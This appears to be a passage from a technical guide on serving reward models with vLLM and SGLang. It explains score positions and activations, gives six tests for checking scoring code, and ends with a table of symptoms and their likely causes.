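vLLM and SGLang are two widely used programs for running language models on a server. Both were built mainly to generate text, and vLLM's developers describe their support for scoring models as mainly a convenience.

For models with causal attention, vLLM reads the hidden state at the last input token by default, according to vLLM's *Pooling Models*. Metadata stored with the checkpoint can change this, for example to an average over all tokens. A setting given when the server starts overrides the metadata.

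The last token is the right place to read the score for most reward models, but some were trained at a different position. If a Llama model's padding token is also its end-of-turn marker, Transformers trains the head on the token before the marker, as described earlier. vLLM would read that model's score at the marker itself, where the head was not trained.

The other default to check is the activation, a function that the server applies to the score before returning it. For ordinary reward models, vLLM's *Reward Usages* recommends the `classify` task, which returns class probabilities, and describes the default activation as a softmax. *Pooling Models* gives a fuller rule, in which vLLM uses the checkpoint's `problem_type` setting first, then any metadata from the Sentence Transformers library, and then the number of labels, which selects either a sigmoid or a softmax. For a single output,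 vLLM presumably selects the sigmoid, the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, since a softmax of one number is $e^r/e^r = 1$ for any score $r$.

The table shows what each function does to two responses 1.5 points apart.

| Raw scores | After a sigmoid | Remaining gap | After a softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 0.5 | 0.881 and 0.622 | 0.258 | 1 and 1 |
| 8.0 and 6.5 | 0.9997 and 0.9985 | 0.0012 | 1 and 1 |
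| −6.0 and −7.5 | 0.0025 and 0.0006 | 0.0019 | 1 and 1 |

Applying a sigmoid to the scores preserves their order, so best-of-n selection and benchmark accuracy usually stay the same, but policy training changes. In the second row, the reward gap is nearly 1,300 times smaller, so the drift penalty outweighs it. A prompt's offset partly determines which row it falls into. Centring the scores before applying the sigmoid, as Yuan and colleagues did, keeps typical scores on the steep part of the function.

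Rounding can then also destroy the order. In the 16-bit format bf16, the numbers just below 1 are 0.0039 apart. If the server computes or stores the sigmoid in that format, every raw score above about 6.2 becomes exactly 1, and the best responses tie. If no such rounding has occurred, $\log(p/(1-p))$ recovers the raw score from a returned value $p$. It is simpler to turn the activation off, which in vLLM means setting `use_activation` to false to get the raw output.

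The request in Ding's guide contains `"activation": False`, but the current vLLM configuration has no field called `activation`. A server that ignores unknown fields would apply the sigmoid without raising an error. If every reward in the training log lies between 0 and 1, the field name is the first thing to check.

A softmax is worse for a model that outputs several ratings, because it keeps only the differences between them. A response rated 3 on all five attributes and another rated 1 on all five both get 0.2 for every attribute.

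The task name also affects what vLLM returns. In an older version, the `reward` task returned values for all positions without a softmax, while `classify` returned one value from the last token with a softmax. The newer documentation replaces the `reward` call with `classify` or `token_classify`. A script that switches from `reward` to `classify` therefore gets one transformed number instead of a list of raw ones. If vLLM has no implementation for a custom model whose class name ends in `RewardModel`, the automatic conversion treats it as an embedding model and returns a vector scaled to length 1, which isn't a score.

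The example in vLLM's guide to reward models also needs adapting. It shows how to call a Skywork model, but it sends the plain text "Hello, my name is", which has no roles, answer or end marker, so the result doesn't measure answer quality. Real requests need the fully rendered conversation. If the program sends it as text, the server tokenises it and may add a second start marker. Sending token IDs, where the server accepts them, avoids that.

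SGLang runs reward models with the option `--is-embedding`. SGLang's *Reward Models* lists the supported families, including the Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, but doesn't specify which token position the score comes from or which activation is applied to it. According to SGLang, the `/classify` endpoint was originally designed for reward models, while the similar `/v1/classify` returns probabilities. For classifiers that label each token, SGLang describes a softmax over the classes, or a sigmoid for models with several independent labels. If the softmax also applied to a reward model with one output, every score would be 1, so `/classify` is the better endpoint to try first.

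vLLM treats the InternLM2 reward models and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B as token-level models, which return a value for every token, whereas SGLang lists both architectures as returning a single score. For these models, code moved from SGLang to vLLM has to select the final token's value.

### Six tests, in order

These tests are ordered from least to most effort, and a failure in one usually makes the results of later ones hard to interpret. They should use the same code and server that will produce the real scores.

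1. **Compare token IDs with the training code.** Take about ten varied conversations, including one with several turns, one with a system message and, if relevant, one with a tool call. Pass each through the code that prepared the training data and through the scoring program. The two lists of IDs should be identical. For the sky example in Llama 3's format, both have 21 entries. Comparing decoded text isn't enough, because different tokens can decode to the same string.

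2. **Print the token at the scored position and the one before it.** For a finished answer, Llama 3 should give the last token of the answer followed by the end-of-turn marker, and Qwen2 the end marker followed by a newline. The scored token should be the same for every conversation in the batch. If a server doesn't reveal the position, load the model in Transformers, apply the head at the intended position and compare the result with the server's score.

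3. **Score one conversation alone and in a padded batch.** First score it twice without changing anything. The results should agree almost exactly. If they don't, dropout may still be on. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and Huang and colleagues disable it throughout. Then put the conversation in a batch with a much longer one, padded on the right and afterwards on the left. Differences of thousandths of a point are normal.

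4. **Score it with and without the end marker.** The score should change. If it is exactly the same for every response, the marker isn't reaching the head. The program may be skipping it as padding, or adding it back automatically. A model whose format has no end marker, such as DPA-Mistral, is a legitimate exception. The size of the change varies too much between models to have a correct value.

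5. **Swap in wrong prompts.** Score each response under its own prompt and under four others drawn at random, and count how often its own prompt gives the highest score. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. For the seven models whose markers Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed, the figure in the normal format was 88 to 99 percent. A result far below that suggests that the user's message is missing or that the ending is wrong.

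6. **Reproduce a published benchmark score.** The result should be within about 1 point.

A useful control for the fifth test is to replace every response with the same polite, empty reply. No prompt then fits the reply better than another, so the original prompt should win about 20 percent of the time. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski got 19 to 21 percent. In their harder version, the alternatives are three related prompts that ask for something different. The same seven models scored 94 to 97 percent on it, where guessing would score 25 percent.

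A new reward model has no published score to reproduce, so the equivalent of the sixth test is to run the held-out pairs through the server and compare the accuracy with the accuracy that the training code logged for the same checkpoint.

### How close a reproduction should come

The 1-point tolerance comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who checked their scoring code against published results before using it. They made twelve comparisons across seven models on RewardBench or RewardBench 2. The largest gap was 1.0 point and the median was 0.35.

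ArmoRM was harder to reproduce. Its published scores use the combined output of its gating network, not its helpfulness rating alone. With the combined output, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came within 1.2 points of the published score on RewardBench but were 4.8 points too low on RewardBench 2, and the cause isn't clear.

Using the wrong output can affect much more than a benchmark score. On HelpSteer2, a wrong prompt lowered ArmoRM's helpfulness rating by 3.6 standard deviations and its combined score by 2.3. Differences between prompts accounted for 51 percent of the variance in the helpfulness rating and 81 percent in the combined score. Anyone who loads a model with several outputs should check which one the published figure refers to.

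It helps to compare each part of a benchmark separately. RewardBench 2 averages six domains equally, so a 6-point error in one domain moves the total by only 1 point. A real fault, such as mishandled system messages, could cause an error of that size, and the total would still pass.

Numerical precision explains very little of such gaps. The previous section mentioned a correlation of at least 0.9996 between scores computed in 16-bit and 32-bit precision. If the rounding errors are independent of the scores, a correlation $\rho$ corresponds to an error with a standard deviation of

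$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{0.9996^2} - 1} \approx 0.028$$

times that of the scores. For a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, that is under 0.06 points. Two responses 0.2 points apart would then swap places less than 1 percent of the time. A larger discrepancy needs another explanation. Because a correlation ignores constant shifts and changes of scale, the mean and the spread of the two sets of scores should match too.

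Some models are sensitive to the software that computes attention. Skywork tells users of its 27B model, which is built on Gemma 2, to enable a particular attention setting for the best performance. One plausible reason is that Gemma 2 limits the size of its attention values, and not every implementation has applied that limit. If the tokens match but the score is still several points low, the attention implementation is worth checking.

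Truncating a long input can also lower its score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a limit of 4,096 tokens and confirmed that the longest input in their HelpSteer2 tests had 3,746. Logging the length of the longest input and the number of inputs truncated takes almost no effort.

The benchmark test compares responses to the same prompt, so it can't detect a change in prompt offsets. Applying a sigmoid to the scores also leaves most of its results unchanged, but if rounding produces ties, the results depend on how the benchmark counts them. The test also covers only the code it runs through. Many developers use the benchmark's own loading and formatting code, and a good result then shows that the checkpoint is sound, but not that the server or the trainer uses it correctly.

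### From symptom to likely cause

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every score is exactly 1 | The server applies a softmax to a single output |
| Every score lies between 0 and 1, many of them close to 1 | The server applies a sigmoid, perhaps because it ignored the setting that turns it off |
| The server returns a long vector of length 1 | It treats the reward model as an embedding model |
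| The server returns one number per token | The request uses a token-level task |
| Scores change each time the model is loaded | The saved files lack the scalar head |
| Scores change between identical calls without a reload | Dropout is on |
| Training loss stays at 0.693, with accuracy and margin near zero | The program reads both scores inside the shared prompt |
| A score changes by whole points with the other conversations in the batch | The padding ID is wrong or the attention mask is missing |
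| Scores are identical with and without the end marker | The program skips the marker as padding or adds it back |
| Token lists differ only by one extra token at the start | The template and the tokenizer both add a start marker |
| A response's own prompt barely beats wrong prompts | The end marker or the user's message is missing |
| Accuracy is far below 50 percent | The chosen and rejected columns are swapped |
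| The benchmark score is several points low, although the tokens match | The program uses a different output or attention implementation from the published test |
| Benchmark accuracy is right, but the policy hardly improves | A sigmoid has compressed the rewards, or the reward model suits this policy badly |
| More and more responses run to the length limit | The score for unfinished responses is higher than many finished ones get, or the template closes truncated answers |
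| Responses grow wordier when a model with several ratings supplies the reward | The program reads the verbosity rating |
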